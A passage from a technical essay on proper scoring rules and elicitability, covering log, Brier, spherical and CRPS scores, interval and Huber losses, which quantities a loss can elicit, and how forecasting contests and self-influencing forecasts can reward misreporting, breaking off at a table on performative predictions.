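Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant keeps it proper, but converting it to a "skill" score can easily make it improper. Skill is the improvement over a simple reference forecast, and meteorologists often compute that reference from the same outcomes they are scoring. The outcomes then affect the scale as well as the error, and forecasters may no longer get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Murphy found in 1973 that one skill score could encourage considerable hedging, while another, calculated over a whole collection of forecasts,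 was approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more.

### The price of a confident error

The log and Brier scores agree on the best report but punish bad ones very differently. Gneiting and Raftery also discuss the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the whole vector of probabilities. On a yes/no question that resolves yes, it is

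$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}}$$

Dividing by the length leaves only the direction of the vector, and the expected score is highest when the report points in the same direction as the belief. The table gives all three as losses, where the spherical loss is 1 minus the spherical score.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier loss | Spherical loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
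| 50% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.990 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier and spherical losses never exceed 1, and they are almost the same for a report of 1% as for one of 0.1%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance but reports zero raises their expected Brier loss by only 0.0001. Their expected log loss is infinite, because they would incur an infinite penalty if the event happened.

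*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) interprets the log score in terms of betting, which helps explain the infinite penalty. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds for a 40% chance of yes, and a gambler believes the chance is 60%. The gambler bets 60% of their money on yes and 40% on no. A yes multiplies their money by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and a no multiplies it by $0.4/0.6$, or about 0.67. The logarithm of that factor is the gambler's log score minus the bookmaker's. A gambler who gives an outcome zero probability bets nothing on it, and loses everything if it happens.

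With three or more outcomes, the log score is also the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that this holds even without the smoothness condition in the original proof from the 1960s. Other proper scores also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. Suppose the delayed product ships at 2 months. One forecaster gave 50% to 2 months and 50% to 4, while another gave 48% to 2 months and 26% each to 4 and 6. The first has the better log score because it gave 2 months a higher probability, but the second has the better score under Brier's original formula, 0.41 against 0.50, where lower is better.

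Whether that counts against the Brier score depends on what the score is for. Winkler argued in 1969 that keeping a forecaster honest and evaluating the forecaster afterwards are separate uses of a score, and that only a logarithmic payoff suits both. A training reward is mainly used to keep the forecaster honest, and any strictly proper score can do that, at least in theory.

### Densities and intervals

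For a continuous quantity such as a temperature, the log score uses the probability density $f$ instead of a probability, so the reward for an outcome $x$ is $\log f(x)$. This reward can be positive because a density can be greater than 1. Changing the units, such as from months to days for a duration, shifts every score by the same constant.

Forecasters can game the log density score when the outcomes are not truly continuous. If a program records shipping dates in whole months but accepts any density, a forecaster can raise the score by putting very narrow, tall spikes on the whole numbers, without knowing anything more about the product. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scoring the probabilities of the recorded values instead of densities prevents this.

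A forecaster who can't state a whole density can state an interval. The central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile. In general, for an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss the outcome with probability $\alpha$, the interval score is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-x)^+ + \frac{2}{\alpha}(x-u)^+$$

The first term is the width, and the others are penalties for an outcome below or above the interval. The score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the two endpoints' quantile losses, so quoting the true quantiles is optimal. For the delayed product at the 90% level, each month outside the interval adds 20 to the score. The interval from 2 to 30 months has a score of 28, its width. Ending the interval at 6 months would reduce the width by 24 months, but a 10% chance of missing by 24 months would add 48 to the expected score. At the 60% level, each month outside the interval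 adds only 5, and the interval from 2 to 6 months has the lower expected score, 16 compared with 28.

The interval score is a better test of interval forecasts than checking how often the intervals contain the outcome and how wide they are. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts for a process whose uncertainty changes over time and compared three methods for constructing a 95% interval. All three methods' intervals contained the outcome about 95% of the time. One method had the smallest average width, 3.79, because it shrank the interval to a single point whenever uncertainty was highest. The intervals built from the true quantiles were wider, averaging 4.00, but had the better interval score, 9.55 against 10.64.

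### CRPS

The log score gives no credit for being close. If the product ships at 6 months, a forecast split evenly between 4 and 6 months gets the same log score as one split evenly between 6 and 30. Matheson and Winkler proposed a family of scores in 1976 that includes the best-known solution, the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It treats a numeric forecast as a series of yes/no forecasts, one for every threshold $y$: will the outcome be at or below $y$? The forecast probability is $F(y)$, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these questions:

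$$\text{CRPS}(F,x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(y)-\mathbf 1\{x\le y\}\big)^2\,dy$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1\{x \le y\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each Brier score is proper, so their sum is also proper.

Suppose the forecaster reports the honest distribution for the delayed product, which then ships at 6 months. For thresholds between 2 and 4 months, the forecast was 40% and the answer was no, which adds $0.4^2 \times 2 = 0.32$. Between 4 and 6 months, the forecast was 70% and the answer was still no, which adds 0.98. Between 6 and 30 months, the forecast was 90% and the answer was yes, which adds $0.1^2 \times 24 = 0.24$. The CRPS is the sum, 1.54 months. If the forecaster puts all the probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error of that value.

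| Product ships at | Honest distribution | All probability on 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.14 | 2 |
| 4 months | 0.74 | 0 |
| 6 months | 1.54 | 2 |
| 30 months | 20.74 | 26 |
| Expected CRPS | **3.06** | 3.80 |

The median is the best single number under absolute error, but the honest distribution still scores 0.74 months better. CRPS also penalizes probability more the farther it lies from the outcome. If the product ships at 6 months, a forecast split evenly between 4 and 6 months has a CRPS of 0.5, while one split evenly between 6 and 30 months has a CRPS of 6.

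The CRPS is also twice the quantile loss, averaged over all levels:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,x) = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau\big(F^{-1}(\tau),\,x\big)\,d\tau$$

where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the forecast's $\tau$-quantile. To see why, spread each quantile loss over the thresholds that lie between the quantile and the outcome. A threshold $y$ below the outcome contributes $\tau$ for every level whose quantile is at or below $y$, that is, for every $\tau$ up to $F(y)$. Adding up $\tau$ from 0 to $F(y)$ gives $F(y)^2/2$, which is half the Brier score at that threshold. A threshold above the outcome contributes $1-\tau$ for every level above $F(y)$, which adds up to $(1-F(y))^2/2$, again half the Brier score. A forecaster who reports a fine grid of quantiles and receives the average quantile loss is therefore working for approximately half the CRPS.

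Gneiting and Raftery give a third form, which is useful when the forecast is a set of samples:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,x) = \mathbb E|X-x| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and the second rewards spread among the draws. Without the second term, the best forecast would put all its probability on the median.

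### Proper scores can rank wrong forecasts differently

The same report is best under every strictly proper score, but real forecasters rarely give exactly that report, and different scores may then rank them differently. For example, suppose two forecasters can only report a normal distribution centred on 4 months, one with a standard deviation of 2 months and the other with 10. Of ten products, nine ship at 4 months and one at 30.

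| | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss at 4 months | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Log loss at 30 months | 86.1 | 6.6 |
| Average log loss | 10.1 | **3.6** |
| CRPS at 4 months | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CRPS at 30 months | 24.9 | 20.4 |
| Average CRPS | **2.9** | 4.1 |

The wide forecast gets the better log score because of a single product. Far from the centre of a normal distribution, the log loss grows with the square of the distance, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it. The log score's sensitivity is valuable if the 30-month wait is real and expensive, but if someone mistyped the date, that one error determines which forecast scores better.

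Gneiting and Raftery found a similar difference in real weather forecasts. They used 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs were too similar to each other, and the typical error of their average was 1.55 times their typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of runs into a normal distribution and looked for the number to multiply its standard deviation by to get the best average score. The best multiplier was 1.62 under the CRPS, 1.84 under the spherical score, 2.18 under a quadratic score similar to Brier's and 2.41 under the log score. The log score favored the widest forecasts because the five runs had sometimes been almost identical and wrong.

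They also tried two improper scores that look reasonable. One was the forecast density at the outcome, without the logarithm, and the other was the forecast probability of landing within one millibar of the outcome. The best factors under these scores were 0.05 and 0.02, which would have turned already overconfident runs into forecasts of near certainty, because both scores reward concentrating probability on the most likely value.

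### One distribution for many users

A forecaster who reports a distribution doesn't have to know what the user will do with it, because each user can compute the mean, a quantile or the chance of meeting a deadline from it. A newsvendor whose costs change can find the new stock level without asking for a new forecast. Wilks regards it as essential to separate the forecaster's job from the decision maker's, because people with different costs should act differently on the same forecast.

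The advantage depends on the distribution being accurate where the user needs it. A distribution with a good average CRPS may still have an inaccurate 0.99 quantile, so someone who needs only that quantile may do better to train a model directly on its quantile loss.

Distributions are also harder to produce and to understand. A yes/no forecast is one number, but a forecast of a shipping date may need dozens that are consistent with one another. Even a single probability can be confusing: Wilks notes that some forecasters, as well as the public, misunderstood the official rain probability, which is the chance of at least 0.01 inches at a particular measurement point, not the chance of rain somewhere in the area. In 1966, before seeing any record of how the new forecasts had performed, Epstein thought an announced 50% might well mean anything from 20% to 80%. Large verification records later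 showed that users could take the numbers more or less literally.

### Honest width and shading toward the middle

For a forecaster with the beliefs in the table, the honest 90% interval for how long the product will take is 2 to 30 months, though a range that wide can look evasive. Giving "3 to 5 months" instead to sound decisive would be hedging in Murphy and Epstein's sense.

On yes/no questions, a report of 50% is honest if the evidence is balanced, though people often suspect hedging when a forecaster stays close to 50%. The report is a hedge if the forecaster believes 90% and wants to avoid looking foolish. A strictly proper score penalizes such caution. For example, reporting 70% with a belief of 90% adds 0.04 to the expected Brier loss and 0.12 to the expected log loss. Even for someone who knows nothing about a particular case, 50% is not the natural answer. Brier's unskilled forecaster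 did best by saying 30%, the frequency of rain.

An outsider can't tell from outcomes alone whether a cautious forecaster believes the probabilities they report or is hedging. If events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen 90% of the time, the reports are too close to 50%, but the forecaster may have believed 70%, or may have believed 90% and reported a lower number. A proper score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the report and the outcome.

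## Which quantities a loss can ask for at all

A forecast of a whole distribution determines every feature of that distribution. The choice of loss matters more when the forecaster reports a single number, and for some quantities no suitable loss exists. A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean and expected quantile loss by reporting a quantile, but no loss makes the variance the best number to report on its own.

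Osband began the general theory in a doctoral thesis in 1985. In 2008 Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable". A quantity $T$ is elicitable if there is a loss $L$ such that, for every distribution $F$ the forecaster might believe,

$$T(F) = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}[L(r,Y)]$$

and no other report does as well. The range of possible beliefs matters. If the forecaster only ever believes symmetric distributions, the mean and the median coincide, and absolute error rewards the mean too.

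### The mixture test

Suppose a quantity has the same value $t$ under two distributions, $F_0$ and $F_1$. Mix them by drawing from $F_1$ with probability $p$ and from $F_0$ otherwise. The expected loss of any report $r$ under the mixture is

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[L(r,Y)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{F_1}[L(r,Y)]$$

If the loss elicits the quantity, the report $t$ minimises both terms and therefore their sum. The quantity must then equal $t$ for the mixture as well, and no loss can elicit a quantity that fails this condition.

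No loss can make the variance the best report in every case. If a product will certainly ship at 2 months, the variance of its shipping time is zero, and the same is true if it will certainly ship at 6 months. If a coin toss decides between the two dates, the variance is 4. But any loss that makes zero the best report in both certain cases also makes zero the best report for the coin toss.

The width of a 90% interval fails for the same reason, since it is zero in both certain cases and 4 months for the coin toss. The variance also fails on yes/no questions, where it is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.09 for a belief of 10% or 90%, but 0.25 for the even mixture of the two. So you can't train a forecaster to state only how uncertain it is, at least not with a loss computed from one number and one outcome.

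### Mean and variance together

A loss can elicit the variance if the forecaster also reports the mean. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) describes the standard method, which is to elicit the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$, each with squared error, and then subtract the square of the first from the second. For the delayed product, these means are 6.2 and 103.6, so the variance is $103.6 - 6.2^2 = 65.16$.

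The forecaster doesn't have to report the mean of $Y^2$. As Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) explain in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts*, a one-to-one relabelling of the reports keeps a quantity elicitable. A forecaster who reports a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ can therefore receive the loss

$$(m-Y)^2 + (m^2+v-Y^2)^2$$

and the true mean and variance are the best pair of reports.

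Frongillo and Kash suggest asking how many numbers a forecaster must report before a quantity can be computed from them. Because the digits of one real number can in principle encode an entire distribution, they mostly count only reports that expected-value equations can determine, as $\mathbb{E}[r-Y]=0$ determines the mean. By that count, the variance needs exactly two numbers when each question resolves once, as real forecasting questions do. If each question resolved twice, independently, one number would be enough, because half the squared difference between the two outcomes has the variance as its mean.

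### Expected shortfall and a quantile

People who manage financial risk often want to know the expected shortfall, which is the average outcome in a given share of the worst cases, such as the worst 20% of all cases. For the delayed product, the worst 20% consists of the 10% chance of waiting 30 months and half of the 20% chance of waiting 6 months. The expected shortfall is therefore 18 months, while the 0.8 quantile is only 6 months.

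Expected shortfall also fails the mixture test. A second product that is certain to ship at 18 months has the same expected shortfall as the first. If a coin toss decides which product you are waiting for, the worst 20% of cases consists of 5 percentage points at 30 months and 15 at 18, so the expected shortfall rises from 18 months to 21. Gneiting proved that no loss elicits expected shortfall alone. He thought this might partly explain why so few researchers had written about evaluating forecasts of it.

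Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, showed that expected shortfall and the matching quantile are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. Let $q$ be the reported 0.8 quantile, and define

$$W(q,Y) = q + \frac{(Y-q)^+}{0.2}$$

This is five times the quantile loss plus the outcome itself, so its expected value is lowest when $q$ is the true 0.8 quantile. That lowest value is the expected shortfall. In the example, the lowest expected quantile loss is 2.36 and the mean is 6.2, which gives $5 \times 2.36 + 6.2 = 18$. For positive outcomes, one loss in Fissler and Ziegel's family is

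$$\log e + \frac{W(q,Y)}{e}$$

where $e$ is the reported expected shortfall. Whatever $q$ is, the best $e$ is the expected value of $W$. The expected loss is then 1 plus the logarithm of that value, so the forecaster also wants $W$ to be as low as possible on average, and gets there by reporting the true quantile.

The variance has a similar structure, since it is the lowest expected squared error. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) uses this similarity to explain why each quantity becomes elicitable when reported with a second one. But of the two pairs, only the mean and variance can be converted into two separately elicitable numbers and back. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that every jointly elicitable pair could be converted this way, but Fissler and Ziegel's result refuted the conjecture.

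A regulator can use the joint loss to compare two banks' risk forecasts. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) proposes doing this with a standard statistical test of the difference in average loss. Because the loss scores the quantile and expected shortfall together, the comparison can't show whether one bank has the better quantile and the other the better expected shortfall.

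### The mode of a continuous quantity

If outcomes are whole numbers, the exact-match loss elicits the mode, and it is essentially the only loss that does. For continuous outcomes, the mode passes the mixture test, but no loss elicits it. Heinrich proved this in 2014 using densities with a tall, narrow spike that contains almost no probability. Few real problems have such densities, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that the result holds even if every density is continuous and has a single peak.

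The argument that no loss elicits the mode of a density starts with a density that is almost flat between 0 and 10 months and rises very slightly to a peak at 3. A loss that elicits the mode must give 3 a lower expected loss than 7. If the peak is at 7 instead, the order must reverse. As the peak gets lower, both densities approach the same flat one, so the two reports must have equal expected losses under the flat density. Repeating the argument on other intervals shows that 3 and 7 must have equal losses for almost every outcome, so their expected losses are equal even when one of them is the mode.

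Asking for more numbers does not make the mode obtainable either. Dearborn and Frongillo, in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018), showed that the mode cannot be computed from any finite set of reports that expected-value equations can determine. Gneiting notes that if a scoring rule counts near misses as hits, the best report approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks, provided the densities are continuous. But when the tolerance is very small, almost every report misses, so the outcomes give a forecaster little to learn from.

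### Many losses for the same quantity

When a quantity is elicitable, there are usually infinitely many losses that elicit it. For the mean they are the Bregman losses. Choose any strictly convex function $\phi$, and the loss is the gap at $Y$ between the curve and its tangent at $r$:

$$L(r,Y) = \phi(Y) - \phi(r) - \phi'(r)(Y-r)$$

If $\phi$ is smooth enough, the slope of the expected loss is $\phi''(r)\,(r-\mathbb{E}[Y])$, which is zero at the mean for every such $\phi$. Squared error comes from $\phi(t)=t^2$, and the loss that some economists recommend for forecasting market volatility comes from $\phi(t)=-\log t$. Savage showed that squared error is the only symmetric loss in this family, apart from rescaling. A loss can therefore penalize forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high, and the mean can still minimize its expected value.

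For the $\tau$-quantile, the family consists of the generalised piecewise-linear losses

$$L(r,Y) = \big(\mathbf 1\{Y\le r\}-\tau\big)\big(g(r)-g(Y)\big)$$

where $g$ is any increasing function. Ordinary quantile loss has $g(t)=t$. With $g(t)=\log t$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error of the logarithm, and the best report is still the median. Squared error behaves differently. If you score the delayed product by the squared error of log months, the best report falls from 6.2 months to about 4.0, because the forecaster should now report the mean of the logarithm and convert it back. Anyone who trains on a log scale to tame large outcomes should know that this changes the target.

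Ehm and colleagues showed that every loss in the Bregman family is a weighted sum of simple losses, one for each threshold $\theta$. Each simple loss can be understood through an investor who can pay $\theta$ for an uncertain revenue $Y$ and invests if the forecast is higher than $\theta$. If the forecast leads to the wrong decision, the investor loses $|Y-\theta|$ compared with someone who knew the outcome, and otherwise loses nothing. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while other members of the family put more weight on high or low ones.

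### Huber loss

Some losses reward a quantity that few people would think to request. Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, with the change at a chosen size $a$:

$$L(r,Y)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 (r-Y)^2 & \text{if } |r-Y|\le a\\ a|r-Y|-\tfrac12a^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The best report is the value at which the errors average zero after you cap each one at $a$ in either direction. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls it the Huber mean. It approaches the median as $a$ shrinks and the mean as $a$ grows. For the delayed product, it is 4.7 months when $a$ is 10 months and 5.8 months when $a$ is 20. Moving the disaster from 30 months to 60 changes neither number. The Huber mean can fall outside the range between the median and the mean: when $a$ is 3 months, it is 3.9 months, slightly below both.

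The Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted Huber loss for temperature forecasts because it had never told its forecasters which number to give. Its staff started from what they thought the public would tolerate. They preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also thought a 9°C error was hardly worse than an 8°C one, so they preferred errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C. In the table, $a$ is 3°C, and the better score in each pair is in bold.

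| Average score | Five errors of 1°C | Four perfect forecasts, one error of 4°C | Errors of 9°C and zero | Errors of 8°C and 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | **0.8** | **4.5** | 6 |
| Squared error | **1** | 3.2 | 40.5 | **40** |
| Huber loss | **0.5** | 1.5 | **11.25** | 13.5 |

Huber loss is consistent with both preferences, whereas absolute error contradicts the first and squared error contradicts the second. Choosing a loss to match preferences in this way is reasonable, but the forecasters then need to know $a$, because their best report depends on it.

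### What the forecaster must know in advance

Gneiting simulated an asset whose daily value was the square of a normally distributed number, the variance of which changed from day to day. The forecasters didn't know how their forecasts would be scored, and a constant forecast of 0.05 beat an informed forecaster under absolute and percentage error. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knew as much as the informed one and also learned the error measure in advance. Relative error in the table is the error divided by the forecast.

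| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (as a ratio) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, reports the mean | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | **5.07** | **0.86** | **1.00** | **0.75** |

A constant forecast beat the informed forecaster under three of the four measures, but no constant forecast beat Mr. Bayes, who reported very different numbers under different measures. Under relative error he reported 2.366 times the mean. Under percentage error, outcomes very close to zero were common enough that a smaller forecast was always better, so he reported 0.0000000001 every day, which is useless for almost any other purpose.

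Gneiting recommends disclosing the loss or naming the target quantity in advance. A named quantity must be elicitable, and the loss must come from the matching family. He argues that if a competition uses measures that reward forecasts of different quantities, entrants should be able to submit a different forecast for each.

### When losses for the same quantity disagree

Naming the quantity is not always enough to determine how forecasters rank, because losses for the same quantity can rank them differently. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that these losses agree on two forecasters if one knows everything the other knows, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss.

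In one of Patton's examples, a quantity moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, a crisis lowers it by a further 5 in 5% of periods, and there is some random noise. One forecaster knows the direction of the ordinary movement, and the other knows whether there is a crisis. Each reports the correct mean given what they know. The expected squared error is 2.19 for the first forecaster and 2.00 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Under the Bregman loss with $\phi(t)=2e^{t}$, which puts more weight on high thresholds, the expected losses are about 2.43 for the first and 2.93 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Both rankings are valid, because the two kinds of knowledge help with different decisions.

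The loss also affects what a forecaster learns if its model is too simple. Patton considers an outcome that equals $X^2$ plus noise, where $X$ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and a forecaster who can only fit a straight line. Squared error gives a slope of 2, and two other Bregman losses give slopes of 1 and 4. Under all three, the best forecast is the outcome's mean given $X$, but no straight line can match that mean everywhere, so each loss produces a line that fits well in a different region.

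Rankings of real forecasts also depend on the loss. Patton compared one-year forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff did better than a survey of professional forecasters, who did slightly better than a survey of consumers. Under some other Bregman losses the professionals moved ahead of the Federal Reserve, and under others they fell behind the consumers. None of these differences was statistically significant, so we can't tell from these data who was best. However, one individual professional beat another under every loss Patton tried.

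Patton concludes that naming the target quantity is generally not enough, and that forecasters should know the exact loss. That seems right when the result will be used to choose or train a forecaster. For comparing forecasts, a less demanding option is to use the thresholds of Ehm and colleagues. If one forecast has a lower average loss at every threshold, it also has a lower average loss under every loss in the family. If the curves of average loss against threshold cross, the user has to decide which thresholds matter.

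### Error measures in forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions have often scored the same forecasts in several ways. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* recounts that the M3 competition used several error measures and also ranked the methods. The later M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, combined two measures: the absolute error divided by the typical size of past changes in the series, and the symmetric percentage error, $2|Y-r|/(|Y|+|r|)$.

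For the delayed product, both measures are lowest for a forecast of 4 months. The expected symmetric percentage error is 50% for that forecast and 68% for the mean of 6.2 months. On a series with outcomes like these, M4's scoring would favour an entrant who reported medians over an equally well-informed one who reported means. Kolassa's invited commentary on the competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), discusses the general problem.

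Mean absolute error can even be lower for a forecast that contains no information than for one based on past data. In an example with 50 test values from R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019), forecasting zero every time had a mean absolute error of 12.4, while forecasting the average of 100 earlier values had one of 15.4. The average had the lower squared error, at 265 compared with 418 for zero.

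But large comparisons of forecasting methods show much less sensitivity to the choice of measure. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study where the common measures differed only slightly. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that there is little evidence that fitting models with a loss that matches the error measure would change how methods compare, and that such matching is impractical because one forecast has too many uses. These findings are weaker evidence against the theory than they may seem. The mean and the median coincide when outcomes are symmetric, so the measures favor nearly the same forecast on roughly symmetric series. Averages over many series can also hide large differences on the skewed ones. A model trained directly on an error measure is closer to Mr. Bayes than to a typical competition entry, because training changes its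 reports to suit that measure.

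## Contests and influential forecasts: when a proper score no longer rewards honesty

The proof that an honest report is best under a proper score assumes that the forecaster wants only to maximize the expected score and that the report does not affect the outcome. The first assumption fails in most forecasting contests. McCarthy stated the second explicitly in his 1956 paper, and most later work on scoring has kept it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), although forecasts often influence what they predict.

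### One prize for the best score

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one of them reports 100% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The exaggeration raises the expected Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize depends only on whose loss is lower. Any report above 70% would win equally often, because it scores better than the rival's 70% whenever the event happens.

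The incentive to misreport can be stronger when forecasters disagree. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and the rival reports 90%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% raises their chance of winning to 80%, because they then win if the event happens. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their score should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1.

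Some contestants choose forecasts to improve their ranking rather than to report their beliefs. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results with one model of the games and another of his competitors' submissions. He used them to search for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Numeric contests have the same problem, though the best misreport need not be extreme. Suppose three forecasters know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest report wins. If all three report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them instead reports just below 0.5, that forecaster wins almost half the time, whereas reporting 0 would win only a quarter.

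*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem can persist in contests with many questions, although many people expected it to disappear there because luck matters less. It also shows that a strong forecaster may gain by reporting probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. Suppose a contest has ten independent questions, and the lowest total Brier loss wins, with ties broken at random. One forecaster knows the likelier answer to each question, which has a 90% chance of being right, and the only rival says 50% every time. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 90%, they win when at least eight of the likelier answers are right and tie at seven, so they have about a 96% chance of the prize. If they report 70%, they win with at least seven right and tie at six, and the chance rises to 99%.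 Their expected Brier loss per question rises from 0.09 to 0.13, but it stays well below the rival's 0.25.

Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive remains no matter how many questions there are. But the gain quickly becomes tiny as questions are added. With 32 questions, the honest leader in this example wins more than 99.9% of the time. They also prove that two contestants will be approximately honest if both have a real chance of winning and each is uncertain enough about the other's reports.

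### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest rule can make honesty strictly better than every other report. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but a deterministic rule picks the winner from a finite number of forecasters, so some different reports must do equally well.

Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. Let $R_i$ be 1 minus forecaster $i$'s Brier loss. With $n$ forecasters and one question, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

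$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j\right)$$

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with their score relative to the others' average. These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. The comparison comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), in which each forecaster is paid their own score minus the average of the others' scores. Forecasters can't change the others' scores by changing their own report, so they do best by maximising the expected value of their own score $R_i$, which means reporting honestly. In the contest between two people who both believe 70%, claiming 100% now lowers a forecaster's chance of winning from 50% to 45.5%.

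Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also produce probabilities that add up to 1, but it would not reliably reward honest forecasts. The sum depends on the outcome, so a forecaster would have a reason to overstate the probability of outcomes for which the sum is small.

The lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With $n$ entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. For a contest with two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no rule that rewards honest reporting does better.

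For contests with many questions, they suggest running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the questions are independent, and forecasters believe that they are, honesty remains optimal and the chance of picking the best forecaster slowly approaches 1 as questions are added. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, cite a result that the number of questions needed grows like $n\log n$, compared with $\log n$ for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest. They know of no significant competition that has used such a lottery, partly because organisers don't want to choose the winner by chance.

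Srinivasan and colleagues propose a deterministic alternative that scores each forecaster against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, chosen for its accuracy on the actual outcomes. A forecaster who said 6% for an event that then happened might be compared with an estimate of 4% instead of 100%. On real forecasting data, the resulting scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. The method's incentives are harder to analyse, and no one has proved that honesty is always the best strategy.

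### Risk and prizes that bend the score

A forecaster who is paid in proportion to a proper score may still misreport if they dislike risk. Suppose the payment in dollars is 1 minus the Brier loss, and the forecaster values money by its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the one before. If they believe the event has a 70% chance, their best report is about 65%. Compared with reporting 70%, they earn a little less if the event happens but more if it doesn't, which reduces their risk.

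A prize that rises faster than the score has the opposite effect. If the payment is the square of 1 minus the Brier loss, the best report for a belief $p$ between one third and two thirds is $3p-1$. Someone who thinks the probability is 60% should report 80%, and anyone who thinks it is more than two thirds should report 100%. A winner-take-all prize is an extreme case, where a tiny improvement in the score can win the whole prize or make no difference to the payment.

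The lottery avoids both distortions. A forecaster either wins the prize or does not, so anyone who prefers to win wants the highest probability of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes a probability $p$ that a startup will find investors. Investors read the forecast, and the startup then finds funding with probability $0.3 + 0.5p$. A report of 60% is self-consistent, because it leads to a 60% chance of funding. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses self-consistency as its standard of honesty, so the report must match what the forecaster believes given that they have made it.

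If the report is $p$ and the resulting probability is $q$, the expected Brier loss is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term measures the inaccuracy of the report, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

| Report | Resulting chance | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
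| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | **0.20** |

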